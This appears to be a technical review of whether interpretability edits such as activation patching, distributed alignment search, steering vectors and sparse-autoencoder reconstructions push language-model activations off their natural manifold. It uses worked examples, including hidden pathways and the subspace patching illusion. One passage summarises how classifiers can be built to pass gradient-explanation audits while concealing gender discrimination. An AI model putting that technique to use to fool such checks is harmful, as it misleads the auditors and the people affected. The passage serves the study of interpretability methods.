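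Such a model can also pull an edited activation back toward natural ones by adding noise and then removing it. This is only loosely a projection, because it produces a likely activation near the edited one rather than the nearest point on a surface. That may help if natural activations are noisy and rarely lie exactly on any surface. However, the model needs far more data than the other methods and can introduce its own errors.

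### Measuring distance from the manifold

The simplest test of an edited activation is its distance to the nearest activations in a sample of natural ones. This distance means little unless it is compared with the same distance for natural activations outside the sample, because even natural activations are far apart when the sample is sparse.

Grant and colleagues also measure the distance to the estimated tangent space at the nearest natural activation. Using the nearest one is important because a point off the manifold can still lie on the tangent space at another activation. For example, every point outside a circle lies on one of its tangents. The point (1, 1) is 0.41 from the unit circle but lies on the tangent at (1, 0).

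Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much activations vary in each direction. If μ is the average of the natural activations and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance is

√((x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ))

If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 covers a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. Both steps have the same Euclidean length, although the second is far more unusual.

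Mahalanobis distance does not detect a hole in the middle of the data. If points are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every point on the circle has a distance of 1.41. By this measure the centre is the most typical point, although the nearest natural point is one radius away.

Two other measures compare a whole set of edited activations with a set of natural ones. Earth Mover's Distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the activations in one set to turn it into the other. Fréchet distance compares only the averages and covariances of the two sets:

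‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

These measures can also disagree. For example, a round, bell-shaped cloud of points with the same centre as the circle and a variance of 0.5 in each direction has the same average and covariance as the points on the circle. The Fréchet distance between the two sets is therefore 0, but the Earth Mover's Distance is 0.39 because most of the cloud lies away from the circle. Fréchet distance would fail to detect an edit that turned the circle into the cloud.

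Both measures need a baseline, because even two samples of natural activations differ by chance. Grant and colleagues use the Earth Mover's Distance between two natural sets as the baseline. They also found that the Earth Mover's Distance between edited and natural activations did not always match how far apart the two looked in a two-dimensional plot.

The choice of measure can matter a lot, as in Luo and colleagues' results for Llama 8B. Activations from their diffusion model looked almost the same as real ones in a plot of the two main directions of variation. But their Fréchet distance from real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. That was only slightly lower than the 6.91 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

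Luo and colleagues also replaced the language model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Its loss rose by 0.05 with the diffusion model and by 0.20 with the sparse autoencoder, a much larger gap than one would expect from their Fréchet distances. The comparison is not exact, because the diffusion model started from pure noise in the Fréchet test and from partly noised real activations in the loss test. Still, an activation's distance from natural ones is at best a rough guide to how well the rest of the network can use it.

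### Sparse or unrepresentative samples

Collecting more activations brings neighbours closer together only slowly when the manifold has many dimensions. On a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the distance between neighbours takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many activations. Researchers therefore usually have to use wide neighbourhoods, in which curvature distorts the estimated tangent, as it did for the sparse sample on the circle. The problem is likely to be worst for unusual texts, whose activations have few close neighbours.

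If the estimate keeps too few directions, it blocks changes that natural text could produce, and the edit may fail to affect its target. If it keeps too many, it admits directions that contain only noise or lead off the manifold. MANCE reduces the second problem by giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours spread further. It also keeps at least eight directions, because TwoNN can give values as low as 1 to 3 on small or noisy samples. However, it uses one number for the whole dataset, which will be too high in some places and too low in others if local dimension varies as widely as Robinson and colleagues found for token embeddings.

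Even a large sample of activations may not cover the right kinds of text. Activations from biographies show how a model represents people and their careers, but they provide little information about how it represents computer code. A manifold estimated from them could exclude ordinary activations from code, and an edit constrained to that manifold could push those activations towards the ones from biographies.

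Changing the model creates a similar mismatch. Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion model on activations from the base version of Llama 8B and then applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. The language model's loss increased by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the base version. The difference is modest, but the two models are closely related, and the harm could be greater with less similar models.

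### Natural in general and natural in context

A natural activation can still be impossible after the preceding tokens. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation for "France" in "The capital of France is" with an activation for "Italy" that the model produced from ordinary text. The later layers combine the new activation with those for the other tokens. The activation for "is" may already contain information about France, so perhaps no text produces this combination.

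None of the distances above would detect the problem, whether applied to single activations or to whole sets. Shuffling natural activations at random among thousands of texts would not change the set as a whole, so its Earth Mover's Distance and Fréchet distance from the original would both be 0. Luo and colleagues' diffusion model has the same limitation, because they trained it on single tokens instead of sequences.

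The weekdays give an idea of how large the error could be. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the scatter among activations for the same day came from the preceding text. So an activation for Monday from one text could be well within the normal range for Mondays but much too far from what another text would produce.

A stricter definition would count an activation as natural only if some prompt produces it exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces a given steered activation at any token position. The result covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, which is the difference between two average activations.

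This definition is too strict to be much use for judging edits. There are infinitely many prompts, but they could all be put in a numbered list, so their activations are like separate dots in a continuous space. Even a tiny random change would almost certainly miss every dot, so the proof doesn't show that steering moves activations far from natural ones. The activation for "Italy" also meets the definition, because a prompt produced it, even though it may be impossible in its new place.

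Grant and colleagues' definition partly accounts for context. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations of the class the edit targets, so an activation could be natural for one class and divergent for another. But a class such as "sentences about Italy" still covers many different contexts.

A full test would compare the edited activation with natural activations that follow the same text. For a long text, these are usually unavailable, because a network without random elements produces only one activation for each token of a given text. Researchers would have to decide which other contexts count as similar, or use a model that predicts each activation from those before it.

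## Do common edits leave the manifold?

Most common edits move activations away from where natural activations lie. For almost any shape of manifold, swapping coordinates between two natural activations will sometimes produce an activation off the manifold, and Grant and colleagues measured departures for three widely used methods. How far the edited activations go, and whether the distance matters, is less clear. A theorem that no prompt produces a steered activation may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because its reasoning seems to apply to edits constrained to the manifold as well.

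### Swapping coordinates

One form of activation patching copies some of an activation's coordinates from one run of a network into the corresponding activation in another run. Grant and colleagues prove that the patched activation can lie off the manifold even when both original activations lie on it.

Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The source activation is c + u and the target activation is c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. The patched activation takes its first coordinate from the source and its second from the target, so it is c + (u₁, v₂). Its squared distance from the centre is

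u₁² + v₂²

If the source is at the right-hand edge of the disc, with u = (r, 0), and the target is at the top, with v = (0, r), then the patched activation's squared distance from the centre is 2r². Its distance is therefore √2·r, or about 1.414r.

This is the worst case. If a researcher picks both activations uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9 per cent of swaps land outside it. If the activations lie only on the circle itself, almost every swap lands off it. For example, swapping one coordinate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives either (1, 1), outside the circle, or (0, 0), at its centre.

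Swapping one coordinate between two points on a manifold can produce a point off the manifold, even when the manifold is flat. For example, the two coordinates are equal everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 0) with that of (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which is 0.71 away from the line.

Grant and colleagues also show that swaps always stay within a set of activations if, and only if, the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. The set must contain every combination because swaps can build any of them. We start with an activation in the set that has the right first coordinate, copy in the second coordinate from another that has the right value there, then the third, and so on. Each step is a swap, so if no swap leaves the set, the finished combination is in it.

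A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The only convex sets that pass this test are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Some non-convex sets also pass, such as the four corners of a square. To pass, a set must let its coordinates vary independently, which is unlikely for the individual neurons of a real network.

The result of the test also depends on the choice of axes. A tilted rectangle fails, but it would pass if the researcher rotated the axes to match its sides. A disc fails with any choice of axes because it has the same shape in every orientation.

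### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns which axes to use. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network follows. For example, a model might compute a + b + c by first adding a and b. DAS then looks for the part of the activation that holds this intermediate sum, and edits it in four steps:

1. Multiply the activation h by an invertible matrix W to get z = Wh.
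2. Divide the coordinates of z into blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for everything else.
3. Copy the block for one variable from the source into the target.
4. Multiply the result by W⁻¹ and let the network continue from there.

Suppose the source is 2 + 3 + 1 and the target is 4 + 4 + 7. Copying the block for a + b should change the model's answer from 15 to 5 + 7 = 12. DAS trains W on many such pairs until the model gives the answers the algorithm predicts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

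This training rewards only the right output, so W may end up containing directions in which natural activations hardly vary, as long as moving along them changes the answer. Even with a perfect W, if two variables are correlated in the data, a swap can create a combination that never occurs naturally, as it did on the diagonal line.

### Measured departures

Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations for three methods:

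- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions, just as many steering methods do. Grant and colleagues repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. They used 100 contexts, with four token positions in each, at every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They took 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model.
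- **DAS** was tested in a version called Boundless DAS, on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 edited activations.

Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance between the original activations and the edited ones. Even a successful edit should produce some distance, because it is meant to change the activation. For a baseline, they therefore replaced each edited activation with a natural one that it was meant to imitate, and measured the distance between the original activations and these natural replacements. All three methods produced larger distances than this baseline.

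The departures occurred even when the edits had the intended effect on behaviour. But Grant and colleagues stress that these results show only that the departures exist, and do not invalidate the methods or their conclusions. They also tested few models, and layer 25 was the only layer with a suitable autoencoder in the software library they used.

At least some of the departure from the manifold in DAS is avoidable. Grant and colleagues added a second training goal that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. When they gave this goal a small weight, the Earth Mover's Distance fell with no loss of accuracy.

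Another experiment used a small network with artificial activations, in which two directions carried all the relevant information. Training W only on the new goal, instead of on the network's outputs, cut the distance along these directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 per cent either way. But the new goal is not a true manifold constraint, because averages can lie off a curved manifold.

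### Errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers had worried about sparse autoencoders before these measurements. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a language model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and found that this changed the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological". One possible explanation is that the reconstructions lay outside the region that the model could handle.

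In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result but attributed it to the comparison with random steps. Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random step spreads evenly over all of them. Lee and Heimersheim instead took steps along the difference between two other natural activations, or between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

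Both kinds of step changed the predictions more than the evenly random steps did. Their effects were generally closer to those of the autoencoder's errors, and nearly the same in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baseline may not fully explain the errors' effects.

This makes Gurnee's result poor evidence that reconstructions leave the manifold. If the manifold has few dimensions, a step in a uniformly random direction is almost entirely perpendicular to it, yet these steps disturbed the predictions least. A large effect on the output can simply mean that the step went in a direction the model uses.

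Comparing the activations themselves gives more direct evidence. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between 50,000 natural activations from Llama 1B and reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two sets of natural activations. The relative gap was much smaller in Llama 8B.

The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the original activation to the error vector typically explained about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

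They suggest that autoencoders largely fail to learn some whole groups of directions. Reconstructions would then vary too little in those directions, which would help explain the Fréchet distance. A single reconstruction might still look ordinary, because it would only be closer to the average than the original.

### Steering vectors and natural differences

Some steering vectors are much longer than the natural differences they are supposed to reproduce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with prompts that contain worked examples of a task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had a shuffled version that paired the same examples with the wrong answers.

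They built a steering vector from averages over correct prompts and added it to the last token's activation in shuffled prompts. For comparison, they also tried a much more thorough edit, which copied in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The thorough edit made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Steering had 54 per cent as much effect in Qwen and 82 per cent as much in Llama, measured by how strongly the model came to favour the right answer.

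At the chosen layer, activations on the correct and shuffled prompts typically differed by 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times those differences. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to match the natural differences, the effect fell below 2 per cent. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect.

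The steering therefore did not work by recreating the natural activation at that layer. A step 77 times the natural length probably took the activations off the manifold, but this is not certain, because the two prompts differed only in how the examples were paired, and activations for unrelated texts may be much further apart. Shih and colleagues also chose tasks and layers where steering had a strong effect, so these ratios may not be typical.

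In another experiment from the same paper, a much more natural edit worked. Shih and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state by adding the difference between two class averages, restricted to 16 directions. The written text stayed the same, but the model computed the next state from the edited value in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. Edits in random directions had this effect in about 2 per cent of cases. The edit may have worked here because training had taught the model to store the state at a known token, where a single edit could change it.

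### No prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. The result holds with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights.

The proof builds on a result from Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. It goes roughly as follows:

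1. Take two different prompts and steer the model on the first. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation and the natural activation for the second prompt. It depends on the model's weights and on the steering vector.
2. If the network's components are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such functions resemble polynomials. Unless they are zero everywhere, they are zero only on a set with probability zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero at just two values of x.
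3. To show that g is not zero everywhere, one example is enough. Setting the steering vector to zero leaves two natural activations, and these differ by the earlier result.
4. The two activations are therefore equal with probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, meaning that one could number them all, so the probability of a match for any pair is still zero.

This version assumes a random steering vector. A second theorem covers the usual kind, which depends on the model's weights. A third covers a vector chosen to turn one prompt's activation into another's. Even with such a vector, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

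Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations with SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and keeps the one whose activation matches. It repeats this for each later token. This is feasible because the number of attempts grows only linearly with prompt length.

They ran the test on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they made it continue with the closest token at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt. The models then responded to this prompt as they would without steering.

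### Reachable and close

The theorem is less informative about the manifold than it sounds, because the same problem seems to affect edits constrained to stay on the manifold. Prompts produce only countably many activations, so even a tiny random change would miss them all. Countably many points take up no length on a curve and no area on a surface, so an edit that projects an activation onto a smooth manifold will almost surely miss them too, unless the method deliberately aims for one. A full proof would have to account for how each method chooses its projection, but the reasoning seems to cover nearly every edit that can vary continuously.

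Exact reachability therefore can't distinguish constrained edits from unconstrained ones. It also doesn't measure how far an edited activation is from a reachable one. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

Natural activations could be packed very densely in the same way. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ sequences of 1,000 tokens. If their activations were spread evenly over a 20-dimensional region, the typical gap between neighbours would be around 10⁻²²⁵ of the region's width. This calculation shows only that the theorem is compatible with extremely small gaps. It doesn't estimate the true gaps, because real activations are not spread evenly and most of these sequences are gibberish.

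Computers round numbers, so a real model can produce only finitely many activations. The theorems do not cover rounding, but SipIt also failed on steered activations from a Llama model compressed to four-bit numbers.

Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come to producing steered activations. Their test provides some evidence that prompts don't come close, because the steered activations were much further from the nearest candidate than natural ones were. But SipIt considers only one new token at a time after a fixed beginning, which covers a tiny share of possible prompts, so a longer or very different prompt might come closer.

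Closeness also depends on which differences matter to the network. Finlayson and colleagues drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as natural ones. Natural activations generally grew in length as they passed through the next layers, while the artificial ones grew less or shrank. Given a random pair with one activation of each kind, comparing their growth identified the natural one with a probability of 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B, at the layer where this worked best. The network could therefore process an edited activation differently from natural ones even if it matched their average and covariance.

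Steered activations can nevertheless end up in regions that natural ones occupy. Finlayson and colleagues found that activations from English and Chinese text lie in separate "basins" in Llama 3.1 8B. The following layers squeeze activations within a basin closer together, relative to those in the surrounding regions. A steering vector computed from the two languages' average activations could move an English activation into the Chinese basin, and the model then usually continued in Chinese. Almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activation exactly. It could still lie some distance from the manifold, because a basin is a broad region rather than a thin surface.

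## What can go wrong inside a network when an edit leaves the manifold?

An edit that leaves the manifold can activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. The output may still change as the researcher predicted, so a behavioural test could support a wrong account of how the network works. The edit can also cause failures that appear only in contexts the researcher did not test. But many departures are harmless, because changes in some directions don't affect the output and small changes in others barely do. Distance from the manifold is therefore a poor predictor of damage on its own.

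### Training leaves the network free off the manifold

A network's later layers are trained only on the activations that its earlier layers produce. If those activations lie near a manifold, the training data do not determine what the later layers do away from it.

Explanation methods score how much each input feature contributed to a classifier's decision. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) considered data that lie on a lower-dimensional manifold within the input space. They proved that for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs everywhere on the manifold and a gradient close to the target.

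Such a classifier exists because the outputs on the manifold determine the gradient only along the d tangent directions. The gradient can take any value along the other D − d directions. If the gradients are scaled so that no component can differ from its target by more than 1, the mean squared error is at most d/D, which is 1 per cent for d = 20 and D = 2,000.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

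0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 × income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), and gender looks unimportant.

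The same trick would mislead someone who edits the features. Raising income by 1 without changing taxes describes an applicant who cannot exist, and it raises the new score by 400.1. If taxes also rise by 0.4, as they do in real data, the new score rises by only 0.1, the same increase the original classifier gives.

Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose explanations showed the number 42 whatever the picture contained. The classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. Projecting the explanations onto an estimated tangent space removed most of the manipulation.

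These classifiers were built to deceive, and the experiments concern inputs rather than activations inside a network. Nothing in ordinary training favours such extreme behaviour off the manifold. The theorem shows that a network can behave normally on natural activations and still behave this way off the manifold, but it does not show how often this happens.

### A hidden pathway in a circuit of three units

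Grant and colleagues use the term hidden pathway for a unit, direction or larger part of a network that is inactive on natural activations in a given context, but that an edit switches on, with an effect on behaviour. They illustrate it with a circuit small enough to compute by hand. Its activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed into three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

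unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The circuit chooses class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Class A has two natural activations, A₁ and A₂, and class B has two, B₁ and B₂.

Suppose a researcher uses mean-difference patching to try to turn class B activations into class A activations. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the researcher adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

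| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ after the edit = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ after the edit = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited activations have positive scores, but B₁ changes class through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. The circuit never uses this unit to recognise class A, so the edit's success is not evidence of how the circuit normally does so.

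B₂ changes class through unit 1, which A₁ also uses, so the effect is arguably partly genuine. The new values of h₁ and h₂ only bring unit 1 up to its threshold. The remaining 0.25 comes from h₄, which is left over from B₂ and is always zero in class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting edited activations onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex set that contains all its natural activations. In this example, the hull is the line segment from A₁ to A₂. Both edited activations project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive and the score is 0. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the manifold.

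That is a fair conclusion for B₁, but the projection also removed the arguably genuine effect on B₂, because it moved the activation to the midpoint between two class A activations, which is not itself class A. Any point on the line through those two activations has the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), and its score is 0.5t − 0.25 when t is above 0.5 and 0.5 − t when t is below. Every point on the line except the midpoint therefore counts as class A. If an edit stops working after projection, the original effect may have been spurious, or the projection may have moved the activation to a point that the network does not process like a natural one.

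### Failures that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can be harmless in every test and still cause trouble later. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and show it by giving the circuit three outputs:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The number c comes from the context. The largest output wins, and ties go to the earlier letter.

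For B₁ after the edit, outputs A and B are both 0.25, and C is c − 0.5. When c is below 0.75, the circuit chooses A, as the researcher intended. Above 0.75, it chooses C, a class unrelated to the edit. Without an edit, C exceeds B only when c is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this threshold at 1, but 1.25 follows from their weights.) So when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the circuit chooses C for the edited activation but not for any of the four natural ones.

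If c was below 0.75 in every test prompt, the edit would pass every test. A steering vector that works on short questions could fail in long conversations for the same reason. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

This is one of the better arguments for constrained edits. If an edit turned B₁ into exactly A₁, unit 3 would stay inactive, and the circuit would respond as it does to A₁ whatever the value of c. The researcher would not need to know that unit 3 exists to avoid activating it.

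### The subspace patching illusion

Methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) look for whatever edit gives the desired output, so they may find hidden pathways more often than a simple average would. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

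The signal passes through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the inputs 5 and 1, then patches the first run's activation into the second along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

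The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although h₃ has not changed. The patch worked because h₁ differed between the two runs, and v turned part of this difference into a change in h₂. Grant and colleagues point out that such a patch must leave the manifold, because h₂ never varies on natural inputs.

A patch can switch on a dormant pathway without being unusually large. In this example, the patch has a length of 2.83, half the distance between the two natural activations. More generally, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a learned direction is never longer than the natural difference it comes from.

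Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect which name is repeated. These heads pass on whether that name came first or second, and later heads use this to predict the other name.

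Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They did the same in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) between the two groups of heads. This part of the layer expands the activation to 3,072 numbers, transforms them and maps them back to 768. The earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

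They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent means the model has no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name. They then repeated each patch without the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, and also patched the whole activation.

| Place | Learned direction | Without the ineffective part | Whole activation |
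|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

All three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself, much like h₁ in the small network. Patching the whole MLP activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. That direction could hardly reflect anything the MLP had learned.

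Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion for facts in GPT-2 XL, where single directions in MLPs could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the ineffective part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation. This may explain why a method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit can succeed by creating a new pathway.

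### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real facts about the network and argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation.

Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal in the network that copies its input. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), in which the changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along that direction has only 20 per cent of the original effect. h₃ would therefore look like an illusion under the test of Makelov and colleagues.

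This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives the patch its full effect. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to make the loss larger.

Their broader point still holds, because the test cannot identify the illusion in this network with or without rescaling. For the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, 40 per cent of the effect remains without rescaling, and all of it remains with rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates can swap their roles. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

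Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component is important if patching it removes about half of the model's preference, because several components often share a signal. For the experiments on facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair and would probably not work for others. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the sentences about Mary and John, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on new names and sentence templates.

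Much of the dispute is about what a patch should show. The MLP patch shows that patching this direction can change the network's answer, but it is poor evidence that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, mainly because random weights gave an even stronger effect.

The comparison with patching the whole activation is less decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues trust, also had a larger effect than the whole activation. Two directions inside a component could also carry real information but cancel out. Grant and colleagues give the example

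y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the result. Patching h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y from 1 to −1. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. But even if it is, the patch works by breaking a relationship that holds for every natural activation.

A manifold constraint would help only partly, because it would also weaken legitimate patches. In the network that copies its input, the natural activations form the line (x, 0, x). Projecting the illusory patch onto this line moves (3, 2, 1) to (2, 0, 2), so the output rises from 1 to 2 instead of 5, and the patch loses three quarters of its effect. The legitimate patch, which changes only h₃, also leaves the line. Projection moves it from (1, 0, 5) to (3, 0, 3), so the output rises to 3 instead of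 5, and the patch loses half of its effect.

### Departures that do no harm

The activation (1, 0, 5) is not natural, but it differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output. Such a change is in the null space of the next weight matrix, which means the matrix maps it to zero. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the rest of the network. A change is in the behavioural null space if adding it to every activation in a chosen set of natural activations leaves each output the same. For example, if only the sign of some coordinate affects the output, changing that coordinate from 0.5 to 3 is harmless, even if 3 never occurs naturally alongside the other coordinates' values.

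Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The illusory patch produced (3, 2, 1), which differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). This difference changes the output by 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the patch is harmless for a claim about the output but misleading for one about which unit carries the signal.

The number of dimensions that can change without any effect varies within a network. In the GPT-2 MLP, a matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of the input dimensions, or three quarters, have no effect on its output. But when Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8, they found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected. Null spaces therefore do little to block the effects of edits to the residual stream, where steering vectors are usually added.

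Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for whether a departure from the manifold is harmful. The researcher projects the edited activation onto an estimate of the manifold, then adds the part that the projection removed to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes. If it never does, the departure is probably harmless, although the test can miss effects that appear only in unusual contexts.

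### How much change do networks tolerate?

Small changes also have little effect in directions where larger changes matter. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. The predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Each natural activation thus seems to sit on a plateau, where small changes make little difference.

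Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's values to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in". The output stayed almost the same near each end of the line and changed abruptly in between. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed steadily.

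Training seems to produce the plateaus. Models with random weights showed almost none, and the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

This tolerance makes small accidental departures less worrying. It also suggests a problem with a safeguard that Grant and colleagues recommend, checking which units an edit switches on. In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from one prompt's activation to another's changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer, while the output jumped only once. A list of changed units would therefore be too long to be useful. The researcher would need to know which of those units stay off for all natural activations in that context.

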